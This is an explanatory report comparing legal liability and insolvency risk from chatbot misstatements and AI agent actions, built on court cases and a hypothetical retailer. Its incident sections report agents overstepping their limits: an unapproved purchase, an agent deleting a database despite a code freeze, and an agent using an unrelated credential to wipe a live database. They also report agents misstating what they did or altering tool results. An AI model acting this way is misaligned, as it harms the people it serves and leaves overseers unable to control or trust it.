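# Liability and insolvency risk when AI agents make mistakes, compared with chatbot errors

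## What changes when an AI system can act and not only answer

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to someone else. When an AI system causes the harm, only the people and companies behind it can be liable, because software owns nothing it could pay with. Who has to pay, and how much, depends a good deal on whether the system could only answer questions or could also act.

A chatbot is an AI system that only produces text or speech, which a person then acts on or ignores. An AI agent carries out steps in other systems, such as making payments, placing orders or changing databases, without a person approving each one. Both can use the same large language model, a program that generates text in response to text.

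Chatbots and AI agents cause loss in different ways. An error of statement is a false or misleading output. It causes loss only when someone relies on it or when it harms the person it describes. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares before he bought full-price tickets. An error of action is a mistaken step that changes money, records or someone's legal position as soon as a computer executes it. Haykel's example is Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs in February 2025 without the reporter's authorisation.

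Software that acts unsupervised is older than language models, and Haykel concedes that high-frequency trading algorithms already affect the world directly and in risky ways. But a trading algorithm does one kind of job in one kind of market, while an agent takes instructions in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, in settings its designers may not have foreseen.

### A retailer with two possible systems

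A hypothetical retailer has net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $3 million, of which $1 million is cash. It uses another company's AI system to handle 40,000 refund requests a month, averaging $60 each. The system misreads the refund policy in 1 percent of cases.

A chatbot can tell customers what refund they are due, but no money moves until a person acts on the answer, whereas an agent works out the refund and pays it.

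The 1 percent error rate is an assumption and does not describe any real product. Real agents also tend to take several steps, each of which can go wrong, so an agent's error rate may differ from a chatbot's on the same task. With the same rate for both, the two versions differ only in whether they can make payments.

### From text to a changed bank balance

In both versions of the retailer's system, the language model only produces text and cannot move money by itself. The agent differs because its developers have connected the model to tools, which are functions in other software that the agent can call to read data or change something. A refund then goes roughly as follows.

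1. The retailer's software sends the model the customer's message, the refund policy and a list of the available tools, with the details that each tool needs.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured instruction for other software to execute. Here it names the refund tool, an order number and an amount.
3. The software around the model picks out the tool call, checks that it has the right form and that the retailer has permitted this tool, and sends it to the payment company with the retailer's credentials.
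4. The payment company's system checks the credentials and the format, then moves the money. The retailer's balance falls and a new row appears in its records.
5. A confirmation goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes a reply to the customer or makes another tool call.

In a basic set-up like this one, the checks in the third and fourth steps confirm only that the instruction is well formed and comes from an account with permission to give it. They don't compare the amount with the refund policy, so a mistaken refund of $60 passes them just as a correct one would. Similarly, a database deletes a row if the account giving the command has the right to delete rows.

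In the chatbot version, a person reads the answer between the second step and the fourth, either an employee before paying or a customer before deciding whether to claim. That reader may be careless or know less than the chatbot, but takes time, handles one case at a time and sometimes notices that an answer is odd. Without that reader, the first person to look at the refund may be whoever reconciles the accounts at the end of the month.

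Some AI systems act with less human involvement than others. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action space. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without outside direction, which depends on how the system is configured. The action space is the set of things the agent can do, which its tools determine. Stein sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with only reasoning tools can still mislead its user, but it cannot act on the mistake. According to Stein, agents in live use have deleted databases because they had tools capable of irreversible actions.

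How much a tool can do also matters. A refund tool can issue refunds and little else, so the retailer can roughly predict what a mistake would look like. A tool that operates a web browser can do whatever the logged-in person could do there. Operator had access to money because the reporter had logged it into his online grocery account, where his payment details were within reach. OpenAI had built in a safeguard to stop the agent from taking irreversible steps, including purchases, without express permission, but the safeguard failed.

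If a person must approve an agent's risky steps, someone again checks its output before it takes effect, and many deployments do something similar. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of practitioners typically let their agents take no more than ten steps before a human intervened. He also expects review to become arduous if general-purpose tools spread, because a browser tool can fetch either a necessary file or malware, and someone has to tell which. An employee who must approve 40,000 refunds a month may soon stop reading them closely.

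### How many agents can touch money and records

Agents are now common in finance, though few firms let them move money. The best recent evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80 percent had deployed agents, which the survey defines to include systems that only support human decisions. Some 46 percent had systems that execute actions within preset rules, 22 percent had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive jobs, such as executing trades,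 initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

These figures are shares of firms, and they do not show how many payments agents make. They also cover a closely supervised industry. Financial regulators do not usually supervise a shop that automates its refunds, so the 9 percent may be a poor guide to retail.

Figures for the wider economy are rougher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put agent deployment in 2025 in single digits across nearly all business functions. McKinsey, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share was about 22 percent, almost unchanged.

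The supply of tools has grown much faster. Stein tracked public servers for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Action tools rose from 27 percent of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Downloads count installations, not payments, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. About 90 percent of server downloads were for software and IT work, so an agent today more typically has access to a company's code and records than to its bank account.

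### The parties

Four parties often appear in disputes over these systems. The provider supplies the model or the agent product. The deployer, the retailer in the example, is the business or person that puts the agent to work and gives it access. The user, here the customer asking for a refund, types the question or gives the task. An outsider is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the provider or the deployer, such as a stranger whose card the agent charges after confusing two account numbers.

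One party can fill several of these roles. A bank that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. The reporter who logged Operator into his grocery account was its user and, in the sense used here, also its deployer. Being both user and deployer may become common if consumer AI tools evolve into agents that carry out tasks on people's behalf, as the FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts.

One company may train the model, another may build the refund product on top of it, and a third may publish the tool that connects the product to the payment system. Some tools come from volunteers who publish code for anyone to use. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39 percent of the AI systems at the UK financial firms and 53 percent of those the firms rated highly material. About a third of respondents said that limited transparency into outside systems constrained their use. A deployer with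 little view into its suppliers' systems may find it hard to show whose mistake caused a loss.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. Legal authority is the power to bind a principal, the person on whose behalf another acts. A password to the payment system does not confer that power, although a court might treat it as evidence of authority. In law, "agent" ordinarily means a person or company acting for a principal, and an AI system does not become one merely because its makers call it an agent.

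### Three routes to compensation

Someone who loses money because of an AI system's error can try to recover it under contract, tort or product liability law. One incident can lead to claims under more than one of these.

A contract claim needs a contract between the two sides. The claimant must show that the other side broke a promise, and damages normally aim to put the claimant in the position they would have been in if the promise had been kept. If the retailer's terms promise a refund and its system refuses one, the customer has a contract claim against the retailer. If the agent overpays instead, the retailer may try to recover the loss from the provider, and the supply contract will largely determine how much it can recover. That contract can cap the provider's liability at a fixed sum or exclude liability for certain losses.

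Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract, so it is the natural basis for a claim by someone who has no contract with the defendant. The most important tort here is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates. The last requirement is a problem for victims of an agent's mistake, because a wrong payment usually causes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Tort law often does not compensate such losses.

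Blycha and colleagues reject another possible defence, that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. They argue that published incidents have already put deployers on notice that agents can exceed their instructions, and that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. This seems right for familiar failures such as a wrong payment, but less clearly right for unusual ones. They treat strict liability for deployers, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, as an open question.

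Product liability makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of fault. According to Haykel, US jurisdictions typically class standalone code as a service rather than a product, which puts it outside these rules, although he sees signs of change. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, by contrast, expressly covers software. Blycha and colleagues point out that, under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective also considers the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

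### Two meanings of insolvency

A successful claim by any of these routes is worth only as much as the defendant can pay. A firm is cash-flow insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, and balance-sheet insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. The two often occur together, but not always. A company with a valuable warehouse but no cash can be cash-flow insolvent even though its assets exceed its debts. Another may owe more than it owns and still pay its bills for years because its largest loans are not yet due.

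A sudden loss larger than the retailer's $1 million in cash would leave it unable to pay suppliers and staff on time unless it could borrow or sell something quickly. If the loss exceeded its $3 million in net assets and it recovered nothing from anyone else, it would owe more than it owns. The retailer pays for the chatbot's errors only when it honours a wrong answer or loses a claim over one, so it has some time to prepare. The agent's wrong payments leave the retailer's account immediately, before anyone has complained.

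## How a wrong answer becomes a legal claim

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the legal claim depends largely on whom it harms. A reader who acts on the answer and loses money will usually claim negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly making a false statement to someone who reasonably relies on it. A person the answer describes wrongly will usually claim defamation, because others have read it and may think worse of them. Separately, a chatbot's promise may bind the company in contract.

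Negligent misrepresentation matters for chatbots because it is an exception to courts' general reluctance to compensate pure economic loss in tort. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, created the exception in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency had extended credit to a client after the client's bank vouched for it, and the client then failed. The judges accepted that a bank could be liable for a careless reference even though the loss was purely financial, but this bank escaped liability because it had given its reference "without responsibility". Courts in Canada and elsewhere adopted the principle. Most US states have a version of the tort, typically limited to information that a business supplies to guide other people's transactions.

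### Moffatt v. Air Canada, element by element

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot answered that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a passenger who had "already travelled" could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But a page linked from that answer stated that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and spent about three months emailing the airline. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada would not refund the difference.

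The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a tort. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation and worked through five elements from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision: a duty of care, a false statement, lack of care in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss.

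The tribunal member established the duty of care in one sentence. Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer, so it had to take reasonable care that what it told that consumer was accurate. It was just as easy to show that the chatbot's statement was false, because the airline's own webpage contradicted it.

The decision deals only briefly with whether Air Canada had been careless. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. It argued only that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, and didn't explain why customers should trust one page more than the chatbot or check one part of a website against another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. This comes close to inferring carelessness from the mistake itself, and a company that presented test results and records of corrected errors would have had a better argument.

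Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In the decision's best-known passage, Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though Air Canada may not have put it that way. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that website, whether on a static page or in a chat window. The argument would probably have failed for a human employee too, since employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

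On reliance, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Moffatt's conduct was consistent with this, since they had asked about the discount before travelling and applied for it the day after booking the return flight.

The loss was a matter of arithmetic. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. Rivers added taxes and charges to reach C$979.48 for both flights and subtracted that from a price paid of C$1,630.36. Air Canada therefore owed C$650.88 in damages, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, or C$812.02 in all. (The two fares listed in the decision actually add up to C$1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

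Lawyers worldwide cite the case, but it is a weak precedent because decisions of a small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an academic mailing list, the law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". The decision also leaves open whether a company can exclude liability for its chatbot in its terms. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but never filed the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved any contractual defence. On the same mailing list, Low asked whether such terms would survive scrutiny against a consumer in any case.

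### Reliance and disclaimers

Of the five elements of negligent misrepresentation, reliance probably limits losses from chatbot errors the most. A customer who doubts the answer, checks it elsewhere or never acts on it has no claim, however wrong the answer was.

The hypothetical retailer's chatbot gives 400 wrong answers a month, which is 1 percent of 40,000. If every one cost the retailer $60, it would pay $24,000. Suppose instead that a quarter of those customers lose money by acting on the answer, and that a tenth of that quarter successfully claim compensation. The retailer then pays 400 × 0.25 × 0.10 × $60, or $600 a month. Both fractions are invented, and real ones will vary a good deal, since people presumably check an odd answer about a $2,000 sofa more often than one about a $20 shirt. But each fraction is below one, so each reduces the total further.

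The second fraction limits what the retailer pays but doesn't reduce the harm, because customers who never claim bear the loss themselves. Moffatt pursued a company for 15 months over a few hundred dollars, and many people would not do the same.

Reliance must also be reasonable, and disclaimers matter most here. A warning that answers may be wrong lets the company argue that the reader should have checked. The strength of that argument depends on where the warning appears and what the company offers the chatbot for. An airline that invites customers to ask its chatbot about fares has a weak argument that they shouldn't have relied on its answers. In Moffatt's case, the link to the correct policy was the nearest thing to a warning, and it did not help Air Canada.

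General-purpose chatbots are a harder case, because the provider does not know what any given user will ask or do with the answer. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes one such case, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT produced an electronic signature for a legal document and described it as binding under a US statute, and that this harmed her business. She argues that her reliance was reasonable because OpenAI had designed the product to communicate with human-like authority, and knew or should have known that paying users would rely on it. If a court accepted that argument, a product's design could weaken the protection its disclaimers give the provider.

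Some people who use a chatbot's answers have a professional duty to check them, and they may end up paying for its mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Under US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have reasonably checked its legal basis, so ChatGPT's error did not excuse the lawyers. Castel gave a lot of weight to the fact that they had kept defending the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. He did not object to lawyers using AI as such.

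### When the answer is about someone else

In general, a defamation claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to at least one other person. The claimant need not have relied on the statement or even seen it. In the United States the claimant must also show fault, which for a private person normally means negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. How readers would understand the statement still matters, because one that nobody could take as fact does little harm to a reputation.

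OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because the person who read ChatGPT's false answer was unusually sceptical. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and the answer included an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about false output and knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit began. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and the ABA Journal reports that he never published it.

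The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent things. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake regardless of the care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and OpenAI's expert gave unchallenged evidence of the company's efforts to reduce errors. Walters also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

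The case only weakly supports the reading providers would like, that disclaimers defeat defamation claims. Besides the general warning, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, as AEI, a US think tank, notes. According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, this whole type of litigation would be over if disclaimers alone were enough. According to the same post, the judge measured OpenAI's care against an industry standard that OpenAI in effect sets, and smaller companies may find that standard harder to meet.

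In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss a Delaware suit by the activist Robert Starbuck, who alleges that Google's AI tools invented a criminal record for him and accusations of sexual assault against him. Google relied on its warnings to users and on the Walters ruling. Judge Adams replied that the Georgia court in that case had ruled only after the parties exchanged evidence, while the Delaware record did not yet show which warning Google had displayed to which users. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. To survive dismissal, a claim need only be possible, so Google can raise its disclaimers again later.

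James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He alleges that its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence. Google told the judge that ordinary users would not take the summaries as conveying facts because of their disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026.

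On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements. They rejected the argument that users know to verify AI answers, and noted that the sources the summary cited did not support its claims, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. Google plans to appeal, and faces fines of up to $285,000 if it breaches the injunction. US judges may pay the decision little attention because German law lacks the actual malice rule, among other differences from American law.

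US providers may also be unable to use Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. The basic difficulty is that no other person wrote the AI's false sentence. In *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion, the law professor Eugene Volokh considers why the statute offers no protection for AI-generated content.

### Are errors of statement cheap?

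Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, and OpenAI owed Walters nothing. But a company whose chatbot makes a false statement may also have to pay to defend a claim, and that can cost far more than the claim itself. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI used at least six lawyers from three firms to defeat Walters, who admitted that he had lost nothing.

Wolf River Electric's suit against Google is better evidence that a false statement can be expensive. Wolf River is a Minnesota solar contractor with 200 employees. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. According to the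 complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. These are a claimant's figures and deserve some caution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) puts the specific lost business described in the complaint at many hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than $24.7 million. The price of a lost contract also overstates the loss, because the company saves the cost of doing the work. Wolf River will also have to show that customers left because of Google's summary. The post still calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, since Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence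 of real losses.

Google tried to move the suit from state to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. The judge decided only which court would hear the case, not whether Google is liable.

Families have also sued chatbot companies over deaths, where damages can be much larger than for a lost fare. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlements leave open whether a court would have found the companies liable. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, for which the company has denied responsibility.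 More families sued OpenAI that November. These suits rest mainly on negligence and product liability, and they challenge how the companies designed the chatbots to behave over long conversations more than any single false answer. Some similar claims involve no death. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), Allan Brooks, who says he had no previous sign of mental illness, traces his case against OpenAI to a conversation that began with a question about pi.

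Even a trivial error can become expensive when a chatbot repeats it. A chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while an employee who misunderstands a policy misleads only the customers on one shift. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. That figure comes from the AI, and Google objects, with some justification, that Starbuck can't say the AI habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on it for this number. Judge Adams let the figure stand for now because it was at least possible.

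Suppose the hypothetical retailer's chatbot tells 40,000 shoppers in a month that they can return sale items, when the policy forbids it. If each shopper bought a $60 item because of that answer and was left with something worthless to them, they would lose $2.4 million in total, which is more than twice the retailer's cash and most of its $3 million in net assets. If only 5 percent relied on the answer and could prove it, the figure would fall to $120,000. The need to prove reliance still protects the retailer, but its liability now depends heavily on a percentage that nobody knows in advance.

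Whether a wrong answer leads to a legal claim also depends on whether customers can sue together. In a US class action, one claimant sues on behalf of many, which makes small losses worth pursuing. Judges often refuse to let misrepresentation claims proceed as class actions because each customer would have to prove that they relied on the false statement. Some consumer protection laws lower that barrier. California's supreme court held in 2009 that only the named claimant has to show reliance under the state's unfair competition law. However, private claimants can generally recover only money they have paid under that law, not damages.

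A company that learns of the error and lets it continue is in a worse position. Starbuck says he warned Google before it produced any of the statements in his suit, and Adams treated those warnings as possible evidence of actual malice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene's amended complaint of October 2026 alleges that false summaries were still appearing in late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong. The retailer, by contrast, can usually correct its chatbot after the first complaint, and some of the shoppers who read the wrong answer will not have bought anything yet.

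## How a wrong action causes loss

OpenAI's Operator made both kinds of error within about a week. In a February 2025 column that the NZ Herald republished, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post describes asking the agent to find him a cheaper internet plan. Operator reported one at $13 a month. Fowler was paying $68, so he doubted the figure and checked the page himself. The plan cost $13 a month less than his existing one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. This error of statement cost him nothing because he caught it. The $31.43 egg purchase was an error of action, and Fowler learned of it from a phone alert after Operator had already paid.

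A wrong action causes loss even if no one relies on it. A refund can go through without the retailer's payment company believing it is due or the customer having read anything. The fractions for reliance and successful claims, which reduced the chatbot's monthly cost, do not apply to money the agent has already paid out.

The size of the loss depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how fast the agent works, how many accounts or records it can reach, how long the error goes unnoticed, and whether other copies of the same agent repeat it. Some of these factors, especially repetition, can also apply to chatbot errors, but they matter more when no reader has a chance to catch the error before it causes harm.

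### An unapproved purchase

Fowler had asked Operator only to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it into his grocery accounts without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, moved on to Instacart, and bought a dozen there for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. After the wrong purchase, Operator also misstated the total as $19.68.

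OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The failure was not very surprising. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published shortly before, describes a test on 607 risky tasks in which the agent did not ask for confirmation in 8 percent of the cases that needed it.

OpenAI had also run the agent without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email, and counted 13 errors. A user could easily reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. These results are nearly two years old, so they are weak evidence of how often today's agents make mistakes. They do show that an error can matter even when it costs no money, as with the medication reminder.

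### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The test version of his app shared a database with the live version, though he had assumed they were separate, so the agent had direct access to real business records. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing in the software should change, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway after some of its database queries came back empty. According to SaaStr, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

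Lemkin asked about a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, and the agent replied that this was impossible. But Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the refund depended entirely on Masad's goodwill. Replit also separated test databases from live ones. Lemkin's main loss seems to have been time, and he has not put a price on it.

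PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, fared worse in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted its live database. Its founder described the incident in a post a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched for others and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to the company's account at Railway, which hosted its data. The agent used the token to send Railway a one-line command, which took nine seconds to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the database.

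The backups that Crane could see had disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model will give a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not it is accurate. Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious how much access each kind of token gave. He also reports that Railway, which keeps offsite disaster backups, later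 recovered all the data. The recovery came too late to help the rental firms on the Saturday. Those firms had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic for the agent's work.

The loss from the deletion depended heavily on Railway's rules. At the time, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the channel that software uses, was immediate. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did, that such a deletion was permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a command inside the database asked for the same help PocketOS had received. Railway replied that the two situations were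 very different because its safeguards covered the deletion of whole volumes.

The same mistake by the same agent can be a nuisance on one system and a disaster on another. Lemkin could reverse the error himself, but Crane needed help from a supplier, which took more than 30 hours to find out whether it could help.

### A tip of 52 million tokens

A payment can be harder to undo than a deletion, because someone else now has the money and may want to keep it. On 22 February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency token but sent its whole holding. Its builder, pashpashpash, explains how this happened in the post-mortem *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

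The builder had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, an account on the social network X and the ability to trade. A stranger then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent had been buying small amounts of the token and sending them to people who begged for money on X. Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded the 200-character limit, and the builder started a new one. The agent read enough in the logs of its earlier conversations to resume the tips, but the new session did not carry over the fact that the wallet already held 52 million tokens.

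A stranger asked the agent for 4 solana, worth about $320 at the time, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook everything in the wallet for the new purchase and sent it all. No hacker was involved, and each step would have been a normal operation for the software that executed it.

The builder puts the loss at roughly $450,000. The agent's own account put it at about $250,000, the figure used in a Finder article republished as B98.5 FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). Both figures are doubtful as measures of cash, because the token was only days old and selling 5 percent of the supply at once would probably have pushed its price down sharply. The builder had also paid nothing for most of the tokens. He does not mention getting any back, but publicity about the mistake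 increased trading, which earned the agent fees, and by the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000.

The builder had put $50,000 at risk, and by his own estimate the agent gave away nine times that. A starting budget does not limit the loss if other money can enter the account. Although this was not a typical business loss, a business account that receives customers' payments all day has the same problem.

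None of the four incidents is known to have bankrupted anyone. But all four victims chose to make their incidents public, and a company that lost millions to its own agent might prefer not to.

### Errors that nobody notices

Fowler, Crane and the builder of Lobstar Wilde all found out about the mistakes quickly. Fowler got a card alert, Crane's database was missing, and many people on X noticed Lobstar Wilde's error. A mistaken refund is harder to notice because it looks like any other refund in the accounts, and the customer who receives it has little reason to complain.

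Future Humanism relays a case, attributed to IBM, in which a customer persuaded an AI customer-service agent to approve an improper refund and then left a positive review. The agent, whose training had rewarded positive reviews, began to grant more refunds outside the company's policy. I would not rely heavily on this second-hand account, but the mechanism is plausible, and good reviews would make the agent appear to be working well.

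An agent that can write to its own logs may make detection even slower. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. Those agents were in a cybersecurity test, and a refund agent may never do anything similar. But a deployer that learns what its agent did only from the agent's own reports is poorly placed to notice a mistake, just as Fowler would have thought he had spent $19.68 if he had relied only on his agent's report.

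### The retailer's ordinary month and its worst night

Suppose the hypothetical retailer's system misreads the refund policy in 400 cases a month, each time in the customer's favour by $60. If the system is a chatbot and 10 percent of the misinformed customers successfully claim the money, the errors cost the retailer 400 × 0.10 × $60, or $2,400 a month. An agent would pay all 400 refunds, which would cost $24,000 a month. (The earlier chatbot figure of $600 assumed that only a quarter of the customers relied on the answer.)

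The gap between agents and chatbots is narrower if some of the agent's errors withhold money instead of paying it out. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, no money moves, and the customer has to notice the error and complain, just as with a chatbot.

Losing $24,000 a month would not quickly ruin a company with $1 million in cash. The loss is also fairly predictable if the errors are independent of one another. With 40,000 refunds a month and a 1 percent error rate, there would be between about 360 and 440 errors in roughly 19 months out of 20, for a monthly loss of about $21,600 to $26,400.

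Errors with a shared cause are much less predictable. Suppose a software change makes the agent confuse cents with dollars, so it pays 100 times the correct amount, and nobody stops it for 12 hours. If refunds are spread evenly over a 30-day month, the agent issues about 667 in that time. Each customer gets $6,000 instead of $60, an overpayment of $5,940. The retailer loses about $3.96 million, or 165 times its loss in an ordinary month.

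| | Chatbot | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month, 400 errors of $60 | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| 12-hour unit error, 667 refunds each $5,940 too high | About $396,000 if 10 percent claim successfully; probably far less | About $3.96 million |

The 10 percent assumption makes the agent cost ten times as much as the chatbot in both rows, but it is much too high for the second row. Hardly anyone could reasonably rely on a promise of $6,000 for returning a $60 shirt, and an employee asked to pay it would probably notice. The more absurd a chatbot's mistake, the more likely a reader is to catch it. The retailer's payment software doesn't check whether an amount is plausible, so an agent's $6,000 refund goes through as easily as a $60 one. Moving from a chatbot to an agent therefore increases the rare, very large loss (the tail loss) by far more than it increases the average loss.

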